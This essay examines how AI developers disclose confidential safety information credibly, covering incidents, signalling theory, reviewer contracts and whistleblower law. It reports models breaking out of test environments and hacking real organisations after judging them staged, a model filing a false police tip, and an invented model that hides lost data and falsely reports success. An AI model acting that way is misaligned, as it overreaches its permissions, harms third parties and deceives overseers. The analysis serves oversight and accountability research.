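# Credible disclosure of confidential safety information from AI companies

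## What AI companies know that outsiders do not

Frontier developers are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. They learn a great deal about a model before anyone outside can use it, because their staff train it, test it for dangerous abilities and often use it inside the company to write code or run experiments. This work produces test results, logs and memos about risk, and outsiders see only a selection. According to Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), the company publishes a "system card" with each model release, a risk report every three to six months and, increasingly, separate reports on model behaviour. Anthropic largely decides what goes into these publications.

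METR, a US non-profit that evaluates frontier models and reviews developers' risk assessments, argues that AI differs from most products because merely possessing a powerful model, or using it in-house, can endanger people elsewhere before its release. Thieves might steal the model's weights, the numbers that anyone with enough computers could use to run it. Employees might misuse it. The model might pursue goals that nobody intended, for instance by sabotaging the company's research. A safety test just before public release comes too late for all of these risks, and METR concludes that the people who bear them deserve to know what the developer is doing about them.

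### What the companies hold

Outsiders know least about models that the public has never used, some of which will never be released. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes one such model. Anthropic had given an internal research model a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model must break into a machine on a practice network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The network was connected to the internet by mistake. When the model could not reach its fictional target, it scanned roughly 9,000 real targets and used well-known techniques to break into one company's application. It stopped only after concluding that the application had a real owner. Anthropic does not plan to release this model. Companies publish system cards when they release models, so without the accident outsiders would probably have learned nothing about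 what this one can do.

OpenAI has made similar partial disclosures. In July 2026 it described problems that arose while its staff were using an unreleased model, which it took down for more testing. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, welcomed the step but thought it a bad sign that this counted as good news. The next month Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the journalist Alex Heath that the company's unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment", according to Mowshowitz. Misalignment means that a model pursues something other than what its developers intended, so the phrase could cover anything from a sloppy habit to attempted sabotage. OpenAI had paused the training of one model, Astra, for two weeks, which suggests something worse than sloppiness, but outsiders could not infer much more than that.

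Companies also hold their models' reasoning traces. Many current models write out their reasoning before they act, and this text is often the best available evidence of why a model did something. In another of Anthropic's July cases, the model Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a package containing malicious code to PyPI, the public registry for Python software, and 15 real systems ran it within about an hour. A log of those actions alone would look like a deliberate attack. But early in the trace, the model wrote that if the internet were real, publishing the package would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then dismissed this concern, partly because the computers' clocks showed the year 2026, which it took as proof that the environment was staged.

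Companies differ in how much of this text they release. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. In *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, Mowshowitz (2026) complained that OpenAI's technical report contained essentially none of the agents' verbatim reasoning. He contrasted it with METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by three outside researchers who spent six days on OpenAI's premises.

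Even a full trace is hard to interpret without facts about training. If a developer has penalised a model for writing down bad intentions, the model may have learned to leave them out, so a trace that shows none is weak evidence that the model has none. When METR evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, it listed the assumptions behind its findings, including two that only OpenAI could confirm: that OpenAI had put no direct training pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning, and that it had shared any internal tools known to improve the model's performance drastically.

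Companies also hold evidence of incidents that sometimes even the victims don't notice. Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs in July and found three cases in which its models had broken into real organisations, the earliest in April. Two of the three organisations could be reached at first, and neither had noticed anything. Anthropic began the search only because OpenAI had just disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, and it had found all three cases by the following day, so the evidence had been in its logs, unread, for months.

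On 18 July 2026 the model Claude Haiku 4.5, told to make up and perform example tasks on random web pages, filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website and indicated that it might have information about an unsolved murder. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police learned of this from Anthropic in October and then found the tip in their records, marked as spam. The police criticised the company for taking two months to report it, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). Australia's government similarly complains that OpenAI took 84 days to notify it of a breach of the national health-care system, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), a second-hand summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. Outsiders cannot tell whether a company knew about an incident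 for two months before reporting it or took two months to find it.

How quickly a company finds such things depends on its monitoring. Developers use AI monitors to read the logs of other AI agents and flag suspicious behaviour, which human reviewers then examine. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes four automated layers, starting with probes that read a model's internal activity and ending with an automated investigation, after which people respond. An outsider who reads this description still does not learn what share of all model activity passes through the layers. In September, after the hacks, OpenAI's research chief Mark Chen told MIT Technology Review that the company now monitors its training runs, according to *Media Monitor*. The word "now" implies that some earlier runs were not monitored, which nobody outside the company could have seen.

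Finally, developers write their own assessments of whether a model could cause a catastrophe, and the public versions omit material. METR (2026) read an unredacted copy of Anthropic's report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might commit sabotage, and commented on what the public version left out. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that its models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automating research and development, based partly on a staff survey about how people used the model. In a later review that drew partly on non-public material, METR (2026) found the survey's sample too small and its questions too coarse. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no" in its summary, an error that would be hard to spot without the survey responses.

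METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but wrote that it would probably have disagreed based on the evidence in the public report alone. Evidence that had come in since the model's release, including METR's own tests, persuaded it.

### Why companies keep it back

Some of this secrecy protects the public. Attackers could use a detailed account of how a model got into a company's servers as instructions. When Anthropic described its models' unintended actions in October, it left the affected organisations unnamed, both at their request and to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Publishing a list of the gaps in an AI company's own monitoring would likewise help a thief or a disloyal employee, and perhaps a misaligned model too. METR accepts that transparency can reduce security, and notes that keeping a model's existence quiet gives some protection. It thinks developers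 can treat dangerous capabilities the way researchers treat software flaws, which they do not announce as soon as they find them. This comparison supports delaying disclosure, but it is a fairly weak argument for permanent silence.

Privacy is also a good reason to keep some information confidential. In the most serious of Anthropic's July cases, a model got into a database and reached several hundred rows of a real company's data. Publishing the raw transcript might have leaked the data a second time.

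Keeping trade secrets mainly protects the company, since a competitor can learn from a training method or train its own model on another model's written reasoning. It also protects the public to some extent, because a criminal or a hostile state could use the same methods to build a dangerous model, but that is probably not a company's main concern. Withholding information to avoid legal liability or embarrassment protects only the company. A frank internal memo may become evidence in a lawsuit, and an account of a bungled test makes bad publicity. In *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, the policy researcher Miles Brundage writes that companies fear sharing too much will hurt them commercially, legally and in reputation. One remedy he suggests is to make disclosure compulsory, so that no company has to take the commercial risk of going first.

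But a single omission can serve several of these purposes at once. Withholding an affected agency's name protects the agency but also keeps reporters from asking for its side. Anthropic said the October cases had minimal real-world impact. The Philadelphia police, who did comment, spoke of grieving families and told technology companies to stop their systems from giving false information to law enforcement.

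Concerns about misuse, security and privacy are strong reasons not to publish a transcript, but much weaker reasons to withhold it from a careful reviewer who has signed a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a contract that forbids revealing specified information. Fear of liability or embarrassment is a reason to withhold it from anyone who might later talk. A company that refuses to show the evidence even to a reviewer under an NDA is therefore probably protecting itself, though it might have an honest worry about a reviewer who also works for its rivals.

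### Getting information out and having it believed

A company that decides to speak has a second problem, which is getting outsiders to believe it, and more disclosure does not automatically solve this. Brundage sets a demanding standard: outsiders should have high confidence that a developer's statements about its risks and precautions are both complete and accurate. He points to the Volkswagen emissions scandal as a warning. Volkswagen's diesel cars had official emissions results, but the cars' software detected the test and reduced emissions only while it lasted, so the results were worthless as evidence of what the cars emitted on the road.

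A company's account can also be accurate but incomplete without any dishonesty. Anthropic's July account of three break-ins was quick and detailed, but it missed a fourth, from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the first search had overlooked the set of transcripts containing it, which staff came across in August while gathering material for METR. The company then widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts, of which a first automated pass flagged 9.2 million for closer review, and found nothing else as severe. As this case shows, completeness is harder to establish than the authenticity of a given transcript, because the company itself may not know whether the evidence it shows includes everything relevant.

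Brundage thinks a great deal depends on making credible disclosure possible. A developer or government that cannot tell whether its competitors are being careful has a reason to cut corners before they do. His suggestions include neutral auditors who vouch for a claim without releasing all the evidence, and rewards for insiders who expose false claims.

### Five channels

A channel, in what follows, is a route by which non-public safety information reaches someone outside the company.

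| Channel | Who speaks | Who listens | Who can stop the message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted intermediary | An outside party that sees confidential evidence and tells others what it shows without releasing all of it | The public, governments, other developers | The company, by refusing access or using contractual powers over the text |
| Structured access | Outside researchers who run their own studies on the company's models or data, under controls | Other researchers, the public | The company, by limiting what they may run, see or publish |
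| Reports to governments | The company, or a government's own testers | A regulator or agency, and the public if the agency publishes | The company, by leaving things out; the agency, by keeping the report to itself |
| Protected whistleblowing | A current or former employee whom the law shields from punishment | A regulator, a legislator, sometimes the press | The employer, through threats or NDAs, wherever the legal shield has gaps |
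| Attestation | The company, using a cryptographic or hardware-backed statement that a stated computation ran on stated inputs | Anyone able to check the statement | The company, by never producing or releasing it |

The company appears in every row of the last column, as "the employer" for whistleblowing, but how much control it has varies. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran its own tests of Mythos 5 and published what it saw in August 2026. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, with effects on real people and organisations. The institute had first-hand evidence, so it did not have to wait for Anthropic to find and report the incident.

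### A running case

An invented example makes the channels easier to compare. A developer called Ostler hopes to release a model in two months, and its engineers already use it every day. Ostler's safety team discovers that the model sometimes conceals its errors. In one transcript, the model loses some customer records while moving them between databases. It notices the loss, writes in its reasoning trace that admitting it would make the task count as a failure, and tells the engineer that all the records were transferred.

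The team found a thousand transcripts like this one by searching Ostler's internal logs. No one at Ostler knows how many cases the search missed, and outsiders also don't know how many logs it covered. The team attributes the behavior to a change Ostler made partway through training in how an automated grader scored long tasks. The change made the model far better at finishing those tasks, so any rival would want to know about the grader. The team believes the change also taught the model that admitting an error is penalized more than hiding one.

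The transcripts show that the concealment happens, but they are full of Ostler's source code, its employees' names and its customers' data. An outsider would also need the total number of tasks to work out how often it happens, and the detail about the grader to judge whether Ostler's next model will do the same. If Ostler publishes none of this, it can only state that its model sometimes conceals errors, and perhaps add that this is rare and that a fix is on the way. An engineer on the safety team who thinks the concealment is common and the fix has failed can likewise only say so, without showing the evidence.

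## When an outsider should believe a disclosure

A company's disclosure is credible if the company would have been much less likely to make it if it were false. Ostler, the invented developer whose model hides its errors, could publish "our model rarely conceals mistakes" whether or not it was true, so the statement alone should hardly change anyone's mind. The same statement deserves more weight from a reviewer who has searched Ostler's logs and would have published the opposite if she had found frequent concealment. Economists have studied this difference since the 1970s, mostly between sellers and buyers. An AI company is in a similar position to a seller because it knows more than its audience and cares what the audience concludes.

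### Cheap talk and costly signals

Economists call a message "cheap talk" when the sender gives up nothing by sending it and nobody can check it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a sender who knows a fact and a receiver whose response affects them both. In the model, the sender divides the possible facts into bands and reports only which band the truth lies in. How much the receiver learns depends on how far the two sides' interests diverge. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes *Cheap Talk*, the sender can reveal everything if both sides want the same thing, but the receiver learns nothing useful if they want exactly opposite things.

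For example, suppose a model's risk lies somewhere between 0 and 100, with every value equally likely. The public wants precautions that match the risk, and the company wants precautions ten points lower. The company can then credibly say only whether the risk is above or below 70. If it says "below", the public settles on precautions of 35, the middle of that range, and if it says "above", the public settles on 85. A company whose true risk is 70 would like precautions of 60, exactly halfway between 35 and 85, so it doesn't care which message it sends. Companies with less risk prefer to say "below" and companies with more prefer to say "above", so both messages are honest. Nobody would believe a more precise number, because the company would understate the risk. If the company wanted precautions 25 or more points lower than the public did, it could not credibly say anything about the risk.

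Sam Altman's phrase "various degrees of misalignment" gave little detail. Outsiders could reasonably believe it because he had little obvious reason to invent it.

A company can do better by taking an action that would harm it too much if its claim were false. Michael Spence analysed education this way in 1973. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) summarises the idea as talented workers buying more education than less talented ones to show employers what they can do. The signal works because education is harder for the less talented. An action that is equally hard for everyone is much weaker evidence. OpenAI's two-week pause in training Astra was presumably expensive, but it is poor evidence that the company fixed the problem, because the pause cost the same whether or not the repair worked. Inviting a reviewer who is free to publish is a better signal of safety, because it is far riskier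 for a company with something to hide.

### Why silence ought to be bad news

When a company can prove what it says, outsiders can also learn from what it leaves out. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) describes a seller with a closed box that holds between zero and 100 apples. The seller may be vague but can't lie. If he says nothing, buyers can conclude the box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have said "at least three". If he says "at least six", there are exactly six, because with seven he would have said "at least seven". Buyers assume the worst consistent with what he says, so the seller does best to tell them everything.

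Economists call this "unravelling", because one group after another does better by disclosing than by staying silent. Kevin Smith of Stanford explains it with students' grades (Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*). Grades run evenly from 2.0 to 4.0, and at first only students above 3.8 reveal theirs. The rest average 2.9, so anyone between 2.9 and 3.8 gains by revealing their grade. Once they do, the silent students average 2.45, and those just above 2.45 reveal theirs too. This continues until only the student with the lowest grade has nothing to gain. Milgrom proved a similar result for a salesman with several pieces of data about a product, and called the buyer's attitude "extreme skepticism".

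This argument does not hold for AI. If it did, safe companies would publish their evidence, slightly less safe ones would follow, and the public could assume the worst about the rest, so nobody would need to force companies to disclose anything. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores developers on what they make public, gave them only 32% for information about risks. They disclosed more about capabilities, which helps them sell their products, and none published evidence about its safeguards that outsiders could reproduce.

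### Where the argument fails

The argument depends on five premises. The first is that outsiders know the company has the evidence. The second is that they can check what it discloses, including any claim to have disclosed everything. The third is that disclosure itself imposes no expense or other burden on the company. The fourth is that the company has only one audience to please, and everybody agrees on which evidence is good news. The fifth is that outsiders draw the harsh conclusion from silence and act on it. For AI companies, each premise fails at least some of the time.

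Ronald Dye showed what happens when outsiders don't know whether the evidence exists. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold even information that would not help a competitor. One of his answers, which Smith sets out formally, is that some managers have nothing to disclose and no way to prove it. Managers with bad news can then hide among them. Let p be the chance that a company has no evidence, μ the average score of all companies, and F(T) the share of companies that score below T. Companies with evidence stay silent if they score below the T that solves

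T = [p·μ + (1 − p)·F(T)·(average score below T)] / [p + (1 − p)·F(T)].

The right-hand side is the average score of all the silent companies, with and without evidence. If scores run evenly from 0 to 100 and there is only a 10% chance that a company has no evidence, T is about 24. So a small doubt about whether the evidence exists lets the worst quarter of companies keep quiet. If the chance is 50%, the worst 41% keep quiet. Dye later found, in *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures*, that firms withhold less as investors become more likely to know whether the firm has received information.

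In Dye's model, a firm lacks evidence only by chance, but an AI company can also lack it by choosing not to look, or not to look very hard. Anthropic's logs contained records of three break-ins for months before anybody searched them. During those months, the company could have sincerely said, "We have no evidence of serious incidents."

Milgrom's proof assumes that the buyer can verify statements like "I have reported everything I know", which he calls an extreme assumption. He suggests but doesn't explore a more realistic version, in which the buyer doesn't know how many pieces of data the salesman holds. This is the version that fits AI. Ostler could release ten genuine transcripts in which its model admits errors, and an outsider would have no way of knowing about the thousand others it didn't release.

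Disclosure can also harm a company, as the economist Robert Verrecchia pointed out in 1983. On the same scale of 0 to 100, if a company would lose the equivalent of 10 points by disclosing, every company that scores below 20 stays silent. A company at exactly 20 would end up with 10 if it disclosed, and also with 10 if it didn't, because outsiders would assume it had the average score of the silent group. In AI the harm is mostly the risk of revealing secrets to rivals or attackers, which is much smaller when only a reviewer under an NDA sees the evidence.

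The same fact can please investors and alarm a regulator, so the premise of a single audience fails. A test in which a model breaks into computers is bad news for public safety, but it also shows that the model is capable. Ostler's change to its grader is good news for investors, useful to rivals and worrying to anyone who cares whether the model is honest. If Ostler doesn't disclose the change, outsiders can't tell which of these groups it had in mind.

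People are less suspicious of silence than the theory requires. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports a laboratory game in which senders could reveal or withhold information. Senders withheld bad news, and many receivers were not sceptical enough of their silence unless they got repeated feedback. Someone reading about an AI company gets hardly any feedback, because the withheld evidence usually stays hidden. The AI industry differs from a laboratory game, and professional readers may be warier, but the result suggests that companies can often stay silent without arousing much suspicion.

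### Certifiers who gain by revealing little

Outside certifiers have their own interests, so bringing one in may not solve these problems. Lizzeri (1999) found in *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* that, under some conditions, a monopoly certifier does best by revealing only whether quality exceeds a minimal standard. It can still capture a large share of the gains from trade.

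Sellers will pay for a certificate that conveys very little because none of them wants to be the one without it, as Celik and Strausz (2026) explain in *Informative Certification*. Suppose products are worth anything from 0 to 100, 50 on average, and a certifier sells a stamp that means only that the seller bought it. If buyers assume an unstamped product is worthless and pay 50, the average value, for any stamped one, every seller will pay almost 50 for the stamp. The certifier then collects nearly all the money, and nobody learns anything. In their own model, Celik and Strausz find that a monopoly certifier will draw out everything the seller already knows but hold back on producing new test results, sometimes producing none.

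These are models of profit-seeking monopolists, and METR is a non-profit, so the results don't transfer directly. They do show how the label "independently reviewed" can be valuable to a company while giving the public almost no information. Lizzeri also found that competition between certifiers can lead to full disclosure, though an AI company that picks its own reviewer might prefer that reviewers compete on leniency.

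A good certifier may still issue a vague certificate. According to *Coarse Grades* (Harbaugh and Rasmusen, 2018), pass-fail certifiers such as Underwriters Laboratories typically keep exact test results confidential. The paper argues that coarse grades can leave the public better informed overall, because firms with mediocre products are more willing to take part. *Certification Design with Common Values* (Asseyer and Weksler, 2024) reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason: a very precise certificate commands a high fee, so fewer sellers buy one, and buyers can't tell sellers who never took the test from those hiding a bad result. The same trade-off applies to AI, where the public may learn less from a demanding review that only one developer accepts than from a modest one that all of them accept.

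### A worked example

Suppose outsiders think there is a 20% chance that Ostler's model has a serious problem, and an honest reviewer detects 80% of serious problems and never raises a false alarm. In 1,000 such reviews, the model would have a serious problem in 200, and the reviewer would find 160 of these and miss 40. If every reviewer publishes, there would be 840 reassuring reports, 800 of them correct and 40 wrong. A reassuring report therefore lowers the chance of a serious problem from 20% to about 5%.

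Next, suppose each company has a silent exit, meaning it can leave a review without the public learning that it did. Companies use it in all 160 cases where the reviewer found a problem. Suppose also that 30% of the other 840 reviews end silently for unrelated reasons, such as a contract dispute or the reviewer falling ill. That adds 252 reviews, including 12 where the reviewer missed a serious problem. Of the 412 reviews that end silently, 172, or about 42%, involve a model with a serious problem. An outsider who knows that a review began and then hears nothing should roughly double their estimate of the chance that the model has a serious problem.

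The published reports are as reliable as before. There are now 588 reassuring ones, and 28 of them are wrong, which is still about 5%. The harm is that the public never sees the unfavorable reports, so anyone who judged the industry by its published reviews would think that reviewers never find problems.

An outsider who doesn't know whether a review began can infer much less from silence. If each company has only a one in ten chance of having been under review, most silent companies were never under review, so silence barely changes the estimate. The table shows how other assumptions also affect it.

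| What the outsider knows | Chance of a serious problem |
|---|---|
| Only the starting estimate | 20% |
| A review ended in a reassuring report | 5% |
| A review began, then silence | 42% |
| The same, but only 5% of the other reviews end silently | 80% |
| The same as the 42% case, but companies exit after only half of the bad findings | 28% |
| Silence from a company with a 50% chance of having been under review | 26% |
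| Silence from a company with a 10% chance of having been under review | 21% |

There have been too few reviews of AI companies for anyone to know how often they collapse for innocent reasons, so the 42% is an illustration, not a forecast. But the gap between 21% and 42% is a strong argument for telling the public when a review starts. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) lists four levels of public disclosure for a review: no information, a statement that it took place, a summary and a detailed report. Even the bare statement would do a lot of good, provided the company commits to publishing it before the review begins. A company that could decide afterwards would withhold the statement when the findings were bad.

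### Six tests

The theory and the arithmetic suggest six tests for any disclosure, whichever channel it comes through.

1. Authenticity, or whether the evidence is genuine. Grossman and Milgrom both assume that the company can't misreport. Without that assumption everything the company says is cheap talk.

2. Completeness, or whether the evidence includes everything relevant. Ostler's transcripts would need to come with the number of tasks and an account of how its team searched the logs.

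3. Who sets the scope. If Ostler steers the reviewer away from half the places where a problem might be, her detection rate falls from 80% to 40%, and a reassuring report leaves a 13% chance of a serious problem instead of 5%. Charnock and colleagues recommend that reviewers get any further information they ask for unless the company has a specific reason to refuse, which it should explain to them.

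4. Who can block publication. A company with an approval right, meaning a contractual power to stop an outside report, can make bad findings vanish, though in the example this leaves the published reports as reliable as before. Power over the wording is more corrosive, because it can turn a bad report into a reassuring one. Outsiders therefore need to know what the company could remove and whether the missing parts mattered.

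5. The reviewer's dependence and competence. A reviewer who overlooks half of what a better one would find, and a reviewer who finds it all but talks herself out of half because she wants to be invited back, both have a detection rate of 40%. From outside they look the same. Competence also varies with the job: *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment* separates generating facts from analysing evidence, and suggests that the two may need very different skills.

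6. The cost of lying. Cheap talk assumes that lies are free and Grossman's argument assumes that they are impossible, and as *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* points out, these are the ends of a continuum. Where a company falls on it depends on how likely it is to get caught and what happens if it does. Fines raise the cost, and so do employees who might talk.

How much each test matters depends on the claim. An outsider should believe a reassuring claim, such as a denial by Ostler that its model conceals errors, only if it passes all six tests. Completeness matters less if Ostler admits that the model conceals errors, because it has still admitted the problem even if it leaves out details.

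### Different sceptics need different evidence

Some sceptics suspect that companies are hiding danger. *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, one such sceptical essay, argues that evaluation organisations reverse the burden of proof by letting development continue until someone shows that a particular system is dangerous. A reader who initially puts the chance of a serious problem at 50% should still put it at about 17% after the reassuring report in the example. That large drop won't satisfy someone who thinks developers should have to prove safety beyond doubt. These sceptics should care most about completeness and scope, because a hidden danger is most likely to be where the reviewer did not look.

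Others suspect that companies exaggerate danger to make their products sound powerful or to bring about rules that would burden smaller rivals. They may see a confession that would impress the first group as marketing. They need to know how often a reviewer raises false alarms, which the example set to zero. Suppose the reviewer wrongly reports a problem in 5% of models that have none. An alarming report then raises a reader's estimate of the chance of a problem from 20% to 80%, but from 2% to only about 25%, so two sensible people can read the same report and still disagree widely. To persuade this second group, a company would do better to show how the test worked, and whether the model did anything similar in ordinary use, than to hire another reviewer who agrees with the first.

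Rival companies and foreign states are harder to satisfy. They want to know whether a competitor is keeping its promises, but they may not trust a reviewer from the competitor's own country, and they would use any secrets they learned. A favorable report that an American company commissioned from an American reviewer would probably do little to reassure the Chinese government, even if it fully convinced the British government. Brundage takes hope from arms control, where adversaries have inspected each other's nuclear weapons facilities, and from inspections of chemical factories, which check for weapons production while protecting trade secrets. He also cites the Joint Verification Experiment, in which American and Soviet scientists helped design a joint test of whether they could detect underground nuclear explosions.

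### Publishing the evidence or trusting a judge

Outsiders could either see the evidence themselves or rely on someone qualified who has seen it. Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face hack, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) for publishing as much of the evidence as possible. She writes that the science of how humans might lose control of AI is so immature that auditors have little to verify. Companies' claims are too vague to confirm or refute, and nobody has settled how to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control. She thinks the world needs far more evidence, which outside investigators should help to produce and then publish.

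Cotra expects three benefits. Companies could copy each other's safety methods. They now learn about these methods mostly from public documents, because sharing details privately with a competitor is socially and legally difficult. Outside scientists, who stand to gain much less than company employees from moving fast, could join the debate over standards. And readers could judge the investigators, which would make it harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly one. Readers would still have to trust investigators not to lie, but would no longer have to trust their judgement on difficult scientific questions. She concedes that nobody can do this perfectly. METR's report on the hack described the investigators' methods but left out their prompts and code.

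One argument for relying on judges is that some evidence can't be published. Charnock and colleagues argue that some risks depend so much on a company's live systems and daily practices that outsiders can barely assess them, if at all, from documents the company could safely share. Insisting on publication may also mean that reviewers see less, since it gives companies more reason to keep them out. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) suggests giving detailed results to governments, which could then assure everyone else that the reviews are reliable, much as bank examiners do. Most people couldn't evaluate the raw evidence anyway. Grossman remarks that a doctor might have to give a patient four years of medical training before he could explain his contribution to the study of ulcers.

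A layperson benefits from publication without reading it, as long as other experts read it and object to the problems they find, so that last point is weaker than it looks. Experts can't do this when the evidence behind a verdict is sealed. The point about evidence that nobody can publish is much stronger. When METR reviewed Anthropic's argument about automated research, it had good reason to accept the conclusion because it had seen more than the public report, while a reader with only that report had good reason to doubt it.

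Cotra's case is therefore strongest on open scientific questions, such as whether Ostler's next model will also learn to hide its errors, where a judge's opinion is only one among several. A judge is more useful for narrow factual questions whose answers lie in confidential records, such as whether Ostler changed its grader. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes four disclosure levels that treat evidence about safety separately from the know-how behind a model's abilities. It compares this to the drug industry, where companies publish trial protocols and data on side effects but not how to synthesise the drug. At one intermediate level, a company shares sensitive material only with vetted researchers who try to replicate the results. At another, it registers that it is withholding something, explains why, and releases it when the risk has fallen. Registration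 deals with part of Dye's problem, because outsiders at least learn that the evidence exists.

Ostler could publish the number of tasks it searched, the share in which the model hid an error, its search method and some transcripts with names and customer data removed. It could share the details of the grader only with a reviewer and say publicly that it had done so. A sceptic would still have to trust the reviewer about the grader, but could check whether the published figures justify the word "rarely".

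## What confidentiality agreements forbid and where the law overrides them

Ostler's reviewer and the engineer who thinks the fix has failed both know about the change to the grader. Whether they can tell anyone else depends mostly on contracts they signed before they learned of it. US law overrides such contracts in some cases, but mainly for people who report lawbreaking to officials.

### What an employee signs

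A new employee at an AI company usually signs an NDA that covers nearly everything she learns at work and binds her after she leaves. If she breaks it, the company can claim damages or seek a court order to stop her from saying more. She normally also agrees that whatever she invents or writes on the job belongs to the company. Ostler therefore owns the transcripts, the scripts that found them and probably the engineer's notes. Taking copies home may be a breach even if nobody else sees them.

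Trade-secret law binds her whether or not she signed anything. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* explains that a trade secret is information that is valuable because it is secret and that its owner makes reasonable efforts to protect. Ostler's change to its grader clearly qualifies, but a court could go either way on the bare fact that the model hides errors. *Title 18* of the U.S. Code punishes trade-secret theft with up to ten years in prison, but only if the person intended to economically benefit someone other than the owner. A person warning the public would usually lack that intent, though the company could still sue her.

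A non-disparagement clause forbids criticism, even when it rests entirely on public facts. An engineer who left Ostler bound only by an NDA could still write that the company is reckless, so long as she revealed nothing confidential. Companies often put a non-disparagement clause in the agreements people sign when they leave, and some have made departing employees' equity depend on it. Equity, meaning shares or similar units, makes up much of an AI researcher's pay and "vests", or is earned, over several years. If the company can cancel equity after it vests, it can punish criticism without going to court.

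Many employment contracts also send disputes to arbitration, where a private arbitrator decides them, usually in confidence, instead of a judge in open court. In 2025 Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former executive at Facebook (now Meta), published a memoir that criticised the company. Meta went to an arbitrator, who ordered her to stop promoting the book. In a November 2026 lecture she argued that AI insiders need protection from contracts like hers, but said she could not discuss her own case, according to Bot Mutiny's *Meta Whistleblower Sarah Wynn-Williams Urges Burnham to Make UK NDA Ban Retrospective* (2026).

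### What an outside reviewer signs

A reviewer also needs to sign an NDA, because few companies would show her their logs without one. Five further terms determine how much the public can learn from her work.

| Term | What it means |
|---|---|
| Approval right | The company can stop the report from coming out |
| Redaction right | The company can remove non-public details from the report |
| Right to describe redactions | The reviewer can publish a redaction statement, a note on whether anything removed mattered to her conclusions |
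| Notice period | The reviewer must show the company the report a set time before she publishes it |
| Silent exit | The company can leave the review without the public learning that it did |

A company can hide unfavorable reports if it has the right to approve publication or if a review can end without public notice. In the earlier worked example, though, the reports that were published stayed as reliable as before.

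A company's right to redact a report does more damage if the reviewer can't describe the redactions. In the same example of 1,000 reviews, 160 reports identify a serious problem and 840 are reassuring, 40 of them wrongly. If companies cut enough text from half of the 160 to make them read as reassuring, there would be 920 reassuring reports, 120 of them wrong, and the chance of a serious problem behind a reassuring report would rise from about 5% to 13%. If reviewers could add one sentence saying that the missing text mattered to their conclusions, readers could discount those 80 reports and the figure would return to about 5%. That sentence need not reveal any secrets, so outsiders should be suspicious of a contract that forbids it.

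A short notice period that the company can't extend does little harm, and it leaves time to fix a security hole before attackers read about it. But Ostler plans to release its model in two months. If a review takes five weeks and the notice period is 30 days, the public will get the report a few days after the model is released.

Outsiders can make these allowances only if they know the terms, so keeping the contract itself secret also damages credibility.

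### Where US law overrides the contract

Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 (18 U.S.C. § 1833(b)), a person is not liable under federal or state trade-secret law for disclosing a trade secret in confidence to a federal, state or local official, or to a lawyer, "solely for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law". She may disclose it to the official indirectly, and she may also include it in a court filing made under seal. Employers must mention this immunity in their confidentiality agreements, including those with contractors and consultants. An employer that doesn't can still sue, but can't recover legal fees or punitive damages.

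By its terms, the immunity covers liability under trade-secret law, not claims for breach of contract. It does not stop the company from firing a whistleblower, or excuse her for opening files she had no right to open. It also doesn't cover disclosures to journalists, METR or foreign officials, so an American who took a trade secret to the UK AI Security Institute could not rely on it. The word "solely" is a risk for anyone with mixed motives, such as an engineer who wants both to report a crime and to start a public debate.

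The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, restricts the use of confidentiality agreements in Rule 21F-17, *Staff communications with individuals reporting possible securities law violations*. Under the rule, nobody may "take any action to impede" a person from communicating directly with SEC staff about a possible securities law violation, and that includes threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The only exception concerns lawyers' work for their clients.

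The SEC has punished companies for the wording of their contracts alone. Legal Dive reports that the SEC fined the investment firm D.E. Shaw $10 million for forbidding employees to give confidential information to third parties, with no exception for SEC whistleblowers. The SEC also fined Monolith Resources $225,000 over separation agreements that stopped people from collecting whistleblower awards. But the rule behind these fines protects only reports about securities law, which mostly concerns honesty towards investors. The engineer could take her evidence to the SEC if Ostler told investors that its model reliably admits its errors, but if Ostler told them nothing on the subject, she would probably have no securities violation to report.

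Most frontier developers have their headquarters in California, where the California Labor Code's *Section 1102.5* (2024) applies. An employer may not adopt or enforce a policy that prevents employees from reporting suspected breaches of a law or regulation to a government agency, to someone with authority over them or to a colleague with the power to investigate. It also may not retaliate against employees who report or who it thinks might report. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the information discloses a breach, but does not have to be right. An employer that retaliates can owe the employee a penalty of up to $10,000, on top of other remedies.

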